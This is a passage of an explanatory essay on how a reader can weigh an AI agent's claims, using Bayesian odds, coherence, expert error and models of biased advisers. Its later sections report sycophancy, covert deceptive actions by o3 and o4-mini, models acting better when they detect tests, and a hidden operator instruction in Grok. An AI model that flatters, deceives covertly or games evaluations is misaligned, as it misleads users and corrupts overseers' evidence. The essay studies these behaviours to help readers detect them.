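The agent's word has made the claim almost a hundred times as probable, but the claim is still almost certainly false. The increase may justify looking up the trials. Suppose the reader finds two large trials, run by separate teams with no flaw in common, and each result is a thousand times as probable if the vitamin works as if it doesn't. Together they have a likelihood ratio of a million, so the odds become 1,000,000/9,999, or about 100 to 1, and the credence is about 99 percent. A reader who still rejected the claim could not defend doing so by calling the claim surprising,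 because the calculation already accounts for that.

The prior in such a calculation is a rough estimate, usually based on how often similar claims have turned out to be true. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the agent's word alone would have brought the credence to about 9 percent. Both estimates lead to the same decision, which is to read the trials before buying the vitamin. (A surprising claim is also some evidence against the agent that made it, which affects how far to trust its other claims.)

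### What a plausible claim gains from being stated

Magnus thinks that readers can count implausibility against a chatbot's claim but can hardly ever count plausibility in its favour. In 2023, he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a term from a handful of philosophy papers. ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see from its name that Popper and Lewis are wrong, and Magnus suggests that this error is a reason to discount everything else the chatbot said about the thesis.

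If a colleague says that the library closes at six, most people believe it, partly because a colleague who was guessing would have said "I think" or "probably". Magnus argues that a chatbot gives no such warning because it cannot distinguish conjecture from assertion. He describes its expressions of confidence or timidity as settings unrelated to the particular claim. If he is right, a plausible claim is about as probable after a chatbot makes it as it was before.

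Testing can show whether the warnings are missing, and the result now depends on the model. In OpenAI's test with missing images, GPT-5 gave confident answers about the images far less often than o3 did. A statement from a model that it cannot see an image is the kind of warning that Magnus thought impossible.

Such warnings could help a reader judge which claims are likely to be true. Suppose 70 of 100 plausible claims are true. If a model states all 100 flatly, the reader can't distinguish them by tone, and each keeps a 70 percent probability of being true. Suppose another model expresses doubt about 20 of the 30 false claims and 10 of the 70 true ones. Of the 70 claims it states flatly, 60 are true, or 86 percent. Of the 30 it doubts, only a third are true. The warnings are informative whether or not the model has beliefs or intentions, as long as it expresses doubt more often when it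 is wrong.

So Magnus's asymmetry holds for models that state guesses as facts, and it weakens as models get better at marking guesses as guesses. There is still reason to expect it, since Marchal and colleagues found in 2026 that models frequently mix fact with speculation. Until a reader knows how a particular model uses words like "probably", the absence of such words is weak evidence that a claim is more than a guess.

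### Why a coherent story proves little

A claim can also seem credible because it fits the other things the agent has said. Details that fit together make a story more convincing, even though each one lowers the chance that the whole story is true. Suppose the agent tells the woman that dairy farms opened upstream in 2016, that they spread manure on fields by the river, that heavy rain washed nitrogen into the water, and that this caused the rise in nitrate. Each claim makes the next seem natural. But if each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 66 percent (0.9⁴).

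Agreement is better evidence when it comes from separate witnesses. If two strangers who have never met both describe a green van with a broken headlight, the best explanation is usually that they saw one. But if witnesses' reports have no connection with the facts, their agreement gives no support to what they say. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that even when witnesses are partly reliable and report separately, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable, other things being equal.

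The sentences in an AI answer aren't independent evidence for each other. A model writes each as a continuation of those before it, so an early mistake tends to produce later sentences that agree with it. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis first, it replied that it had no information. When he began with a related and better-known argument, it went on to write several paragraphs about the thesis, and its answers were often terrible.

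Agreement with textbooks is even weaker evidence. Imagine a student who reports measuring the acceleration due to gravity as 9.81 metres per second squared, with the textbook open at the page that gives this value. The figure is right, but the report doesn't show that the student measured anything. A language model has processed many textbooks, so its answers tend to resemble them whether or not it has used any other evidence, and its mistakes often do too.

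When an agent repeats the textbook value, the reader gains very little evidence beyond the textbook's own. Counting the agent as a second source would count the same evidence twice. If the textbook is wrong, the agent is likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Two expert beliefs that failed in 2026

Experts are sometimes wrong about their own subject. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs that computer scientists had held for decades, including one about the 3SUM problem and one about the all-pairs shortest paths problem.

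The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had found small savings, but nobody had lowered either exponent. Many came to believe that neither exponent could be lowered, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard.

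The conjecture that no faster method exists for the 3SUM problem is unproven. *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture* (Abboud, Williams and Yu, 2018) describes the support for it as "only circumstantial evidence". The computer scientist Bill Gasarch gave his reasons for believing the conjecture in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which he wrote in about 2024. Many people had tried to find a faster method and failed, and he thought none existed. He regretted having no theorem like the one behind the belief that P ≠ NP, which says that a fast method for a single problem would give fast methods for an enormous class of others. For 3SUM, he counted only 15 to 20 problems linked in this way.

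In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, the proof checker used for the Riemann hypothesis. The improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Even if each step took no longer than before, a list of a billion numbers would need less than 2 percent fewer steps. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, so even a small one refutes them.

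The way the hypotheses fell illustrates the limits of coherence. Researchers had found reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another so that a fast method for the second gives a fast method for the first. Both 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths reduce to deciding which connections in a sparse network belong to a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many regarded this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field because it inherited the supposed hardness of the other two. But the reductions showed only that the beliefs were connected. Once Claude had a faster method for a version of the triangle problem, the same reductions produced faster methods for the rest.

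The experts' failed attempts were also less varied than their number suggests, and many failures are weaker evidence that something is impossible if most of them used similar tools. Claude's algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success, using other algebraic identities, including a better-known one from later work by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd.

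The other case concerns multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Calculating each entry of the product separately takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the product. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2.

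In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who expressed "extreme confidence" in that answer. He was sceptical, though he had no strong argument for a higher value. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result to other specialists. Up to that point, the result seemed to be another step towards 2.

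On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4. This was the more surprising half of the result. Aaronson writes that he never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Six days later, Maier noted that nobody outside OpenAI had reported running the Lean code. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had rebuilt it from scratch, and two separate checkers had accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4*, 2026). The formal version leaves out division, which the written proof allows, but Maier points out that this doesn't affect the exponent for infinite number systems such as the real numbers, as Strassen showed in 1973.

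Before October, mathematicians had proved only that the exponent was at least 2 and less than about 2.372, so a value of 9/4, or 2.25, contradicted no proven result. Confidence that the exponent was exactly 2 came from the long fall in the upper limit and perhaps from a liking for round numbers. Someone who had given an exponent above 2 only a 1 in 1,000 chance should still have changed their mind, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million raises that chance to 99.9 percent.

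Gasarch's record suggests caution about expert expectations in this field. He also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time, but Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. He was right about the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true, so he scores himself one out of four. That score probably makes experts look worse than they are, because a single fast algorithm can refute a belief that a problem is hard, while confirming the belief means ruling out every possible algorithm. False beliefs may therefore be overrepresented among those settled so far.

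### How much resistance to offer

People use the word "established" for theorems, well-tested scientific theories and what most experts expect, but these should not all affect the prior equally. The table shows what happens to a claim that contradicts each of them. The priors are illustrative, since nobody can measure them exactly.

| What the claim contradicts | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 95 | After evidence with a ratio of a million |
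|---|---|---|---|
| What most experts expect | 1 in 10 | 91% | over 99.99% |
| A well-tested theory, where people have tested it | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 50% |
| A carefully checked theorem | 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

Readers should give up an expectation quickly once a proof or a careful experiment contradicts it. Until then, the expectation is a good reason to ask for such evidence before believing the opposite. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take this view of their own field, writing that "the hypotheses were made to be tested". Experts may be much surer of some expectations than of others, so readers should ask what evidence supports each one. If the evidence is mainly failed attempts to find a counterexample, a new kind of searcher with different abilities is more likely than another expert to find one.

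A well-tested theory has survived many attempts to find a false prediction in it. In 2011, physicists working on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, because a century of measurements supported the theory of relativity, and the team later traced much of the discrepancy to a loose fibre-optic cable. If an agent analysing data reports a result that contradicts a well-tested theory, the reader should look for a similarly mundane error, such as a wrong unit or a duplicated column.

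Tests support a theory mainly under the conditions tested. Hume thinks that an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first reports of water freezing. But the prince's experience came entirely from a warm climate, so it was weak evidence about what water does in a cold one. Millican worries that Hume's reasoning would leave people unable to accept testimony about any surprising new phenomenon. The odds calculation avoids this problem, because enough separate reports from travellers could overcome the prince's doubts.

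A claim that contradicts a theorem should be the hardest to accept, because it can be right only if the theorem's proof contains an error. If an agent announced a method of multiplying matrices with an exponent of 1.9, a reader could reject it at once, because just writing down the answer requires an exponent of 2. In less obvious cases, a reader should first make sure that the contradiction is real. Mathematicians had proved long before 2026 that methods which only add numbers and pick the smaller of two need about *n*³ steps to find all shortest paths. That theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which also multiplies matrices of whole numbers.

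### When the reader doesn't know what is established

The woman with the river may not know what scientists know about nitrate and dairy farming. She can find out from a document that sums up the field, such as a systematic review, which collects and weighs all the studies on a question, or a statement from a scientific body. She can ask the agent to find one, but she should read it herself, because the agent might also be wrong about what experts agree on.

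Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that agreement among experts is strong evidence and is fairly easy for a novice, who doesn't know whom to trust, to find out about, as in climate science. But the novice has difficulty when a dissenter calls that agreement groupthink. Agreement is stronger evidence when experts reach their views independently, yet scientists rely on each other all the time. A biologist, for example, relies on the theory of evolution without having tested it. Telling healthy dependence from unhealthy dependence takes detailed knowledge of the field, which the novice lacks.

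Levy has the same objection to the other methods on Goldman's list for choosing between experts. In his view, they let people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but they can't help someone who started by trusting the wrong people. A reader who thinks the World Health Organization is corrupt will gain nothing from an agent that cites it.

Levy thinks it is hopeless, for most questions, to try to avoid this by judging the arguments directly, because that takes much of the training that makes someone an expert. He also rejects Goldman's milder suggestion that a novice can notice who argues better, since a well-prepared debater will usually outperform an expert who has not practised debating. The objection is stronger for AI, because even Theta's wrong answers persuaded more people when they came with an explanation.

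Still, Levy allows that choosing between two proposed answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever the rival experts agree about. Novices can also catch some errors, such as the wrong names in ChatGPT's answer to Magnus or a percentage that doesn't match the figures beside it. Such errors are a good reason to trust an argument less. But novices would miss most errors, so finding nothing wrong with an argument gives them little reason to prefer it to a scientific consensus.

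A layperson can often find out what kind of support a consensus has without being able to judge that support. For example, someone who knew nothing about algorithms could have read in the abstract by Abboud and colleagues that the case for the 3SUM hypothesis was circumstantial, and so have been readier to believe the refutation. The date of a review also matters more than it used to. A survey of algorithms from early 2026 would correctly report what experts believed about 3SUM and matrix multiplication, but those beliefs would have been wrong by December.

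## Checking whether the agent's objectives match yours

A source can know the truth and still have a reason to mislead. Suppose a dairy company runs the agent that the woman asks about her river, and the agent replies that nitrate levels depend on rainfall, soil and sewage works. All of that may be true, and every citation may support it, but the answer leaves out the farms. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) lists omission and deliberate vagueness alongside fabrication as ways to mislead people for private gain. Checking each statement is a poor way to find an omission, because the statements that were included can all be true. The agent's competence doesn't protect against this either, since a more capable agent could be better at choosing what to leave out.

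### Interests and bias

Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for choosing, the novice should trust the rival more. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's word counts for less. But bias can also distort the opinions of a sincere expert. For example, an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial interest in giving strong testimony, and this can influence what the witness believes.

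Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

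Bias can make a favourable report weaker evidence and an unfavourable report stronger evidence. Suppose half of new drugs work. A neutral team reports success for 90 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't, while a biased team reports success for 98 percent and 70 percent. A favourable report from the neutral team has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the credence that the drug works from 50 to 82 percent. The same report from the biased team has a ratio of 1.4 and raises it only to 58 percent. An unfavourable report lowers the credence to 11 percent if it comes from the neutral team and to 6 percent if it comes from the biased team, because the biased team rarely reports failure for a drug that works. For the same reason, if the dairy company's agent did blame the farms, the woman should take that seriously.

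Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because novices have trouble detecting them. Researchers competing for funds may all exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, in which case their agreement shouldn't reassure a novice.

Readers also can't judge a source's motives by how it presents itself. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, draws on research that found people look for ability, goodwill towards them, and integrity before trusting someone. Manipulators can fake all three. For example, a news site run by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones once advertised "a strong bias for telling the truth." A chatbot's friendly tone is equally weak evidence of goodwill, because developers can train a model to sound friendly whatever else they train it to do.

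### How much a biased adviser can convey

Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser whose interests are known to differ from the listener's. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). An adviser who knows some fact sends a message about it to a client, who then makes a decision that affects them both. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists the model's assumptions. The adviser can send a false message as easily as a true one, and the client can't verify it. The adviser can't commit in advance to reporting honestly, and the client can't commit to responding in a particular way. The client knows the size and direction of the adviser's bias, and each correctly anticipates what the other will do.

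Suppose a builder inspects a roof and learns what share of it needs replacing. Before the inspection, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly the share that needs replacing, but the builder wants the owner to replace 0.05 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share the owner replaces and the share they wanted replaced.

The builder can't credibly report the exact share. If the owner believed the report, the builder would add 0.05 to it. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the builder would add 0.10, and so on. The builder can still credibly report a rough range, because exaggerating would mean claiming the next range up, which might make the owner order more than even the builder wants.

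*BA 932 Session 3 Cheap Talk and Bayesian Persuasion Models* (Jiang, 2024) derives where the ranges must fall. An owner who learns only the range will order its midpoint. At each cut between two ranges, the builder must be indifferent between the two orders, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the widths grow by 0.2. Three ranges have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.133. With four ranges, 4*w* + 1.2 would have to equal 1, and *w* would be negative. The builder can therefore convey at most three ranges.

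| What the builder says | Share that needs replacing | What the owner orders |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Some" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "A lot" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A builder who finds that 0.10 of the roof needs work would like an order of 0.15. Saying "a little" leads to an order of 0.067, and saying "some" leads to an order of 0.300. The first is closer to 0.15, so the builder tells the truth. "A little" is the most precise of the three statements and the one that goes against the builder's interest.

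The advice is still worth having, since it cuts the owner's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. But its value falls quickly as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be wider than the first by 1, which leaves no room for a first range, so the builder can convey nothing. Even with a small bias, three ranges are only the best case. Wolitzky points out that there is always another stable outcome, in which the builder's words carry no information and the owner ignores them.

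The builder also suffers from the owner's distrust. With three ranges, the builder's average loss is about 0.018, but it would fall to 0.0025 if the builder could commit to reporting the exact share. Both would therefore welcome evidence that the model rules out, such as a photograph of the damage. An agent's links and logs serve the same purpose, since they let the reader check a claim they would otherwise have to take on trust.

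Some conflicts of interest allow more honesty. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants only to make a sale. The buyer will take at most one and doesn't know what either is worth. The seller can credibly say which is better because the seller earns the same from both. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. If one product paid a higher commission, the seller would always recommend it, and the buyer would learn nothing from the comparison. A shopping agent that takes a payment from one brand has the same incentive to recommend that brand.

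People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, advisers conveyed less when their interests differed more from the client's, but consistently more than the theory allows. Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects in their experiment had a limited aversion to lying. They also found that making an expert's incentives public can improve communication without making the advice unbiased, so a reader who sees a disclosure such as "sponsored" may still be getting biased advice.

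### Credibility saved up for later

The roof owner knew which way the builder was biased. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who advises the same person repeatedly. An adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and even a hostile adviser can benefit from doing this for a while. At some point, a hostile adviser gains more by using that credibility to deceive, and the natural time to do so is when a lot is at stake.

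An adviser's good record is evidence of good motives only if an adviser with bad motives would probably have spoiled it. Suppose half of all advisers are friends who always tell the truth, and the other half are enemies who tell the truth about nine $10 decisions and then lie about a $10,000 one. Friends and enemies both give nine true answers, so after hearing them the client should still think there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser is an enemy. If enemies instead lied about one small decision in five, only 13 percent of them would get through nine decisions without lying, and after nine true answers the client could be 88 percent confident that the adviser is a friend.

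*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related case in which the client, not the adviser, has the hidden bias. A biased client will act against its own short-term interest as long as enough remains at stake later. When the bias is large, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves on to bigger ones. With a bias of 1 in the model, each decision has to matter four times as much as the one before. The larger decisions ahead give the client a reason to behave well early on, but it has no such reason at the last decision, which is the largest.

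Something similar can happen even if a language model has no long-term plan. A company can offer an accurate service until people depend on it, then sell influence over the answers. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use, and its test results would then overstate its honesty.

### What plays the part of motives in a language model

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a set of human comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training newly included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users so much that OpenAI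 withdrew it within days.

Grading can also make a model's objectives differ from the user's. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because most tests reward guessing, as many school exams do. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a threshold of 75 percent, an error loses 3 points, so the 30 percent guess now loses 1.8 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 3), while an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right still gains 0.2. Training a model to do well on the usual tests therefore gives it an incentive to hide its ignorance, though not to make the user believe one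 particular answer over another.

Companies that build products on a model, known as operators, give it instructions that users usually can't see. In February 2025, users found that the instructions for Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. A user who asked Grok about misinformation that week could have checked every source it cited and found nothing wrong, without learning that it had been told to ignore others.

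Developers have a commercial interest in keeping people using and paying for their products, and some also sell advertising. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and not let them influence the answers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of advertisements. These promises matter, but a user can't verify them from a single answer.

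The builder model applies only partly to these systems. The builder responds to distrust by exaggerating more, whereas an AI model, once trained, doesn't adjust to how much a particular reader discounts its answers. If its bias is steady and the reader knows its size, the reader can correct for it, like Iizuka's owner of the fast clock. But developers keep training new versions. If readers who discount answers also rate bolder ones more highly, the next version may exaggerate more, which would be closer to the situation Sobel and Crawford described.

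### How often models flatter and deceive

Measurements of sycophancy vary widely because they count different things. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in tests designed to provoke them. Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested models on competition theorems that they had altered to make them false. GPT-5 was the best model they tested, but it still went along with the false version 29 percent of the time. In a study of personal advice, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including in cases that involved deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, so a developer that trains on approval has a reason to keep them.

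A model is sometimes right to give way to the user. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, and about three quarters of those changes corrected a wrong answer. However, when a model gives way this often, its agreement provides little evidence that the objection was correct.

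Deception is harder to measure, because researchers have to know what the model had reason to believe. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In scenarios built to tempt the models, OpenAI's o3 took such actions 13 percent of the time and o4-mini 8.7 percent. Training against this behaviour cut the rates to 0.4 and 0.3 percent. The trained models also became more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and noticing this made them behave better, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

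Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date. But the cheating that Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 suggests that the problem remains. Users also can't assume that better models will be more honest. In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI compared what models said under pressure with what the same models said when asked neutrally, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

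### Tests a user can run

The simplest precaution is for users to hide their own view. The woman asked whether her river was getting dirtier, which suggests an answer. She could have asked what trend, if any, the readings show. Suppose an agent that has been told she blames the farms agrees with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent when she is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise her confidence from 50 to 60 percent. If the same agent hasn't been told her view, and blames the farms 80 percent of the time when they are responsible and 20 percent when they aren't, the ratio is 4, and hearing it blame them would raise her confidence from 50 to 80 percent. Hiding a view is harder when the agent remembers earlier conversations, and a model may also infer it from the user's wording or uploaded files.

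She can also ask the question in two new conversations, saying in one that she suspects the farms and in the other that she owns one of them and thinks the accusation is unfair. If the agent reaches opposite verdicts from the same data, she should rely on neither. If the verdict stays the same, she has some evidence against sycophancy but none against a bias that doesn't depend on the user. This test would not have detected Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources, which applied to all users.

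Asking the agent for the case against a conclusion is a good way to find omissions. The agent might mention a sewage works upstream or a change of laboratory in 2019, which the woman could then look into. A counterargument alone doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, because a language model can write a fluent case against almost any claim, including a true one. An agent with a reason to leave something out may also omit it from both the case for the conclusion and the case against it.

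Users can check for bias by comparing answers given when different interests are at stake. Someone choosing between two products can give an agent the specifications without the brand names, then with the names, then with the names swapped. If the agent's preference follows the name rather than the specifications, that is a sign of bias, though an agent may recognise a product from its specifications alone. The user can also ask an agent whose developer has nothing to gain from the answer. If the two agents disagree, one may just be less competent, and if they agree, they may share a bias, as in Goldman's case of a biased field.

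Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents could help with conflicts of interest among people, for example by auditing the advice of a lawyer or a financial broker. This could help a client who doesn't know what to look for, but the client then has to check the agent for conflicts of interest too.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, even with white lies, and that operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Such rules give users a standard to hold the company to, and the company would be embarrassed to abandon them publicly, so they are a weak form of the commitment that the builder lacked. But they describe what the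 developer intends, not necessarily how the model behaves. The Model Spec already contained its rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and OpenAI later admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

Evaluations by outsiders are better evidence of what a model does. A reader should check which version the evaluators tested, whether the scenarios resemble the reader's own use, and who paid for the work. An operator's instructions can also make a product behave differently from the evaluated model.

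### Can a system without motives have objectives?

Someone who agrees with Pritchard that generative AI has no beliefs may object that it has no objectives to check either. Flattery and lying require a speaker who wants something. If a model wants nothing, "sycophancy" is only a name for a kind of error, and talk of the model's objectives is a metaphor that encourages people to treat software as a person.

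Functionalists, who judge a system by what it does, can reply that its internal states don't matter. Marchal and colleagues apply this standard to honesty, and the same reasoning applies to bad behaviour. A butcher's scale that reads 5 percent heavy has no motives, but its errors all favour the butcher. A customer who knows this has good reason to discount the reading by the same amount whether the butcher adjusted the scale or left a profitable fault unrepaired. Training can produce a similar pattern in a model without anyone intending it, if flattering answers earn higher ratings than accurate ones.

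However, the objection is right about some inferences. People who advise others often dislike lying, as the laboratory subjects did, but a model's politeness doesn't show that it shares this dislike. Sobel's hostile adviser plans ahead and waits for the right moment, but a flattering answer is no evidence that a model has such a plan. Marchal and colleagues say that current agents pursue accuracy mainly as a means to something else, such as a training reward. If so, an agent's honesty in situations where developers rewarded it is weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere, and only tests in those other situations can provide stronger evidence.

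### Which objectives an agent should share

An agent that gave users whatever they wanted at each moment would be a poor source of information, since many users want agreement. Marchal and colleagues propose that agents should instead serve people's epistemic goals, such as gaining knowledge and understanding and avoiding error. They acknowledge that one person's goals can conflict. Someone who wants a quick answer now may also want to understand the subject eventually, and getting quick answers every time can prevent that. In their example, an agent that offers to turn a user's notes into a finished essay encourages the user to hand over the thinking, while one that asks what the user thinks of the structure lets the user keep doing it.

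This could become annoying. The woman with the river may have a council meeting in an hour and want a number, not a lesson in statistics. Marchal and colleagues would have the agent prompt reflection only if the user wants it, and they accept that people may find unrequested perspectives irrelevant or pedantic. An agent can respect her choice about how much to learn, but it still shouldn't mislead her. If the 2024 samples came from different months, the agent should mention this even if she asks for only one sentence, because otherwise she would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

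Conflicts between people are more difficult because society has no single set of epistemic goals. Some people want almost no limits on speech, while others want agents to refuse certain harmful content. Standards of evidence and authority also vary between cultures. Marchal and colleagues consider two possible shared aims: protecting a common stock of verifiable knowledge and including a wider range of perspectives in it. Protecting the stock may require someone to moderate what goes in, and people will disagree about who should do this. Including more perspectives raises the question of how much weight each should get.

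A user might want to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A detailed account would satisfy the user's curiosity but might also lend the theory credibility. One suggested compromise is a small set of limits that no user can remove, such as refusing to incite violence or to create a clear and immediate risk to public health. Within those limits, the agent would add context by default and leave control with the user. In this case, it would explain what flat-Earthers believe and why they are wrong.

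The compromise works well for the shape of the Earth, where the evidence is overwhelming, but less well where people disagree about which facts are worth mentioning. A farmer and an angler might both accept that nitrate rose by 12 percent and still disagree about whether an honest summary should begin with the farms or with the price of milk. No neutral selection of facts will satisfy everyone, so Marchal and colleagues settle for minimum standards of procedure. They want the systems that supply knowledge to be transparent, accountable and open to revision, and not to belong to a single entity. They work at Google, which makes most of its money from advertising and would have to give up some control under their proposal, so by Goldman's reasoning this part of it deserves extra trust.

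## Asking other sources and other AI systems

The woman with the river could also ask a second agent, ask the first one again or call a hydrologist. She would probably feel surer if they all gave the same answer, but whether she should depends on how likely they were to agree even if that answer was wrong.

### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a person has a yes-or-no question, no idea of the answer, and sources that are each right 90 percent of the time. A yes from one source is nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it raises the person's credence in yes from 50 to 90 percent. Two sources are independent if, whatever the true answer is, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. A yes from a second, independent source multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, which is a credence of 98.8 percent.

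If the second source only copies the first, it agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so her credence stays at 90 percent. If it copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, it agrees 95 percent of the time when the first is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and 55 percent of the time when the first is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, so agreement raises the odds only from 9 to about 15.5.

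| Second source | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Credence after both say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 1 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, copies half the time | 1.73 | 94% |
| Independent, right 75% of the time | 3 | 96.4% |
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 9 | 98.8% |

A source's independence can therefore matter more than its accuracy. Agreement from the source that copies half the time is no stronger evidence than agreement from an independent source that is right only 63 percent of the time.

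Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his word. The same goes for people who pass on a rumour without checking it. Goldman proves that a second source adds no confirmation if it is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, even if it agrees only 40 percent of the time.

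A second source can avoid this by reaching its answer separately, as another eyewitness or a new experiment would. It can also start from the first source's reasons, as long as it looks for flaws and would have disagreed if it had found a serious one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Magnus argues that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. His example is the lawyer who asked ChatGPT about court cases it had invented and got false confirmation that they were real. The example involves only one chatbot, so it doesn't show whether another company's model would also have confirmed the cases. Researchers have since measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

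*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

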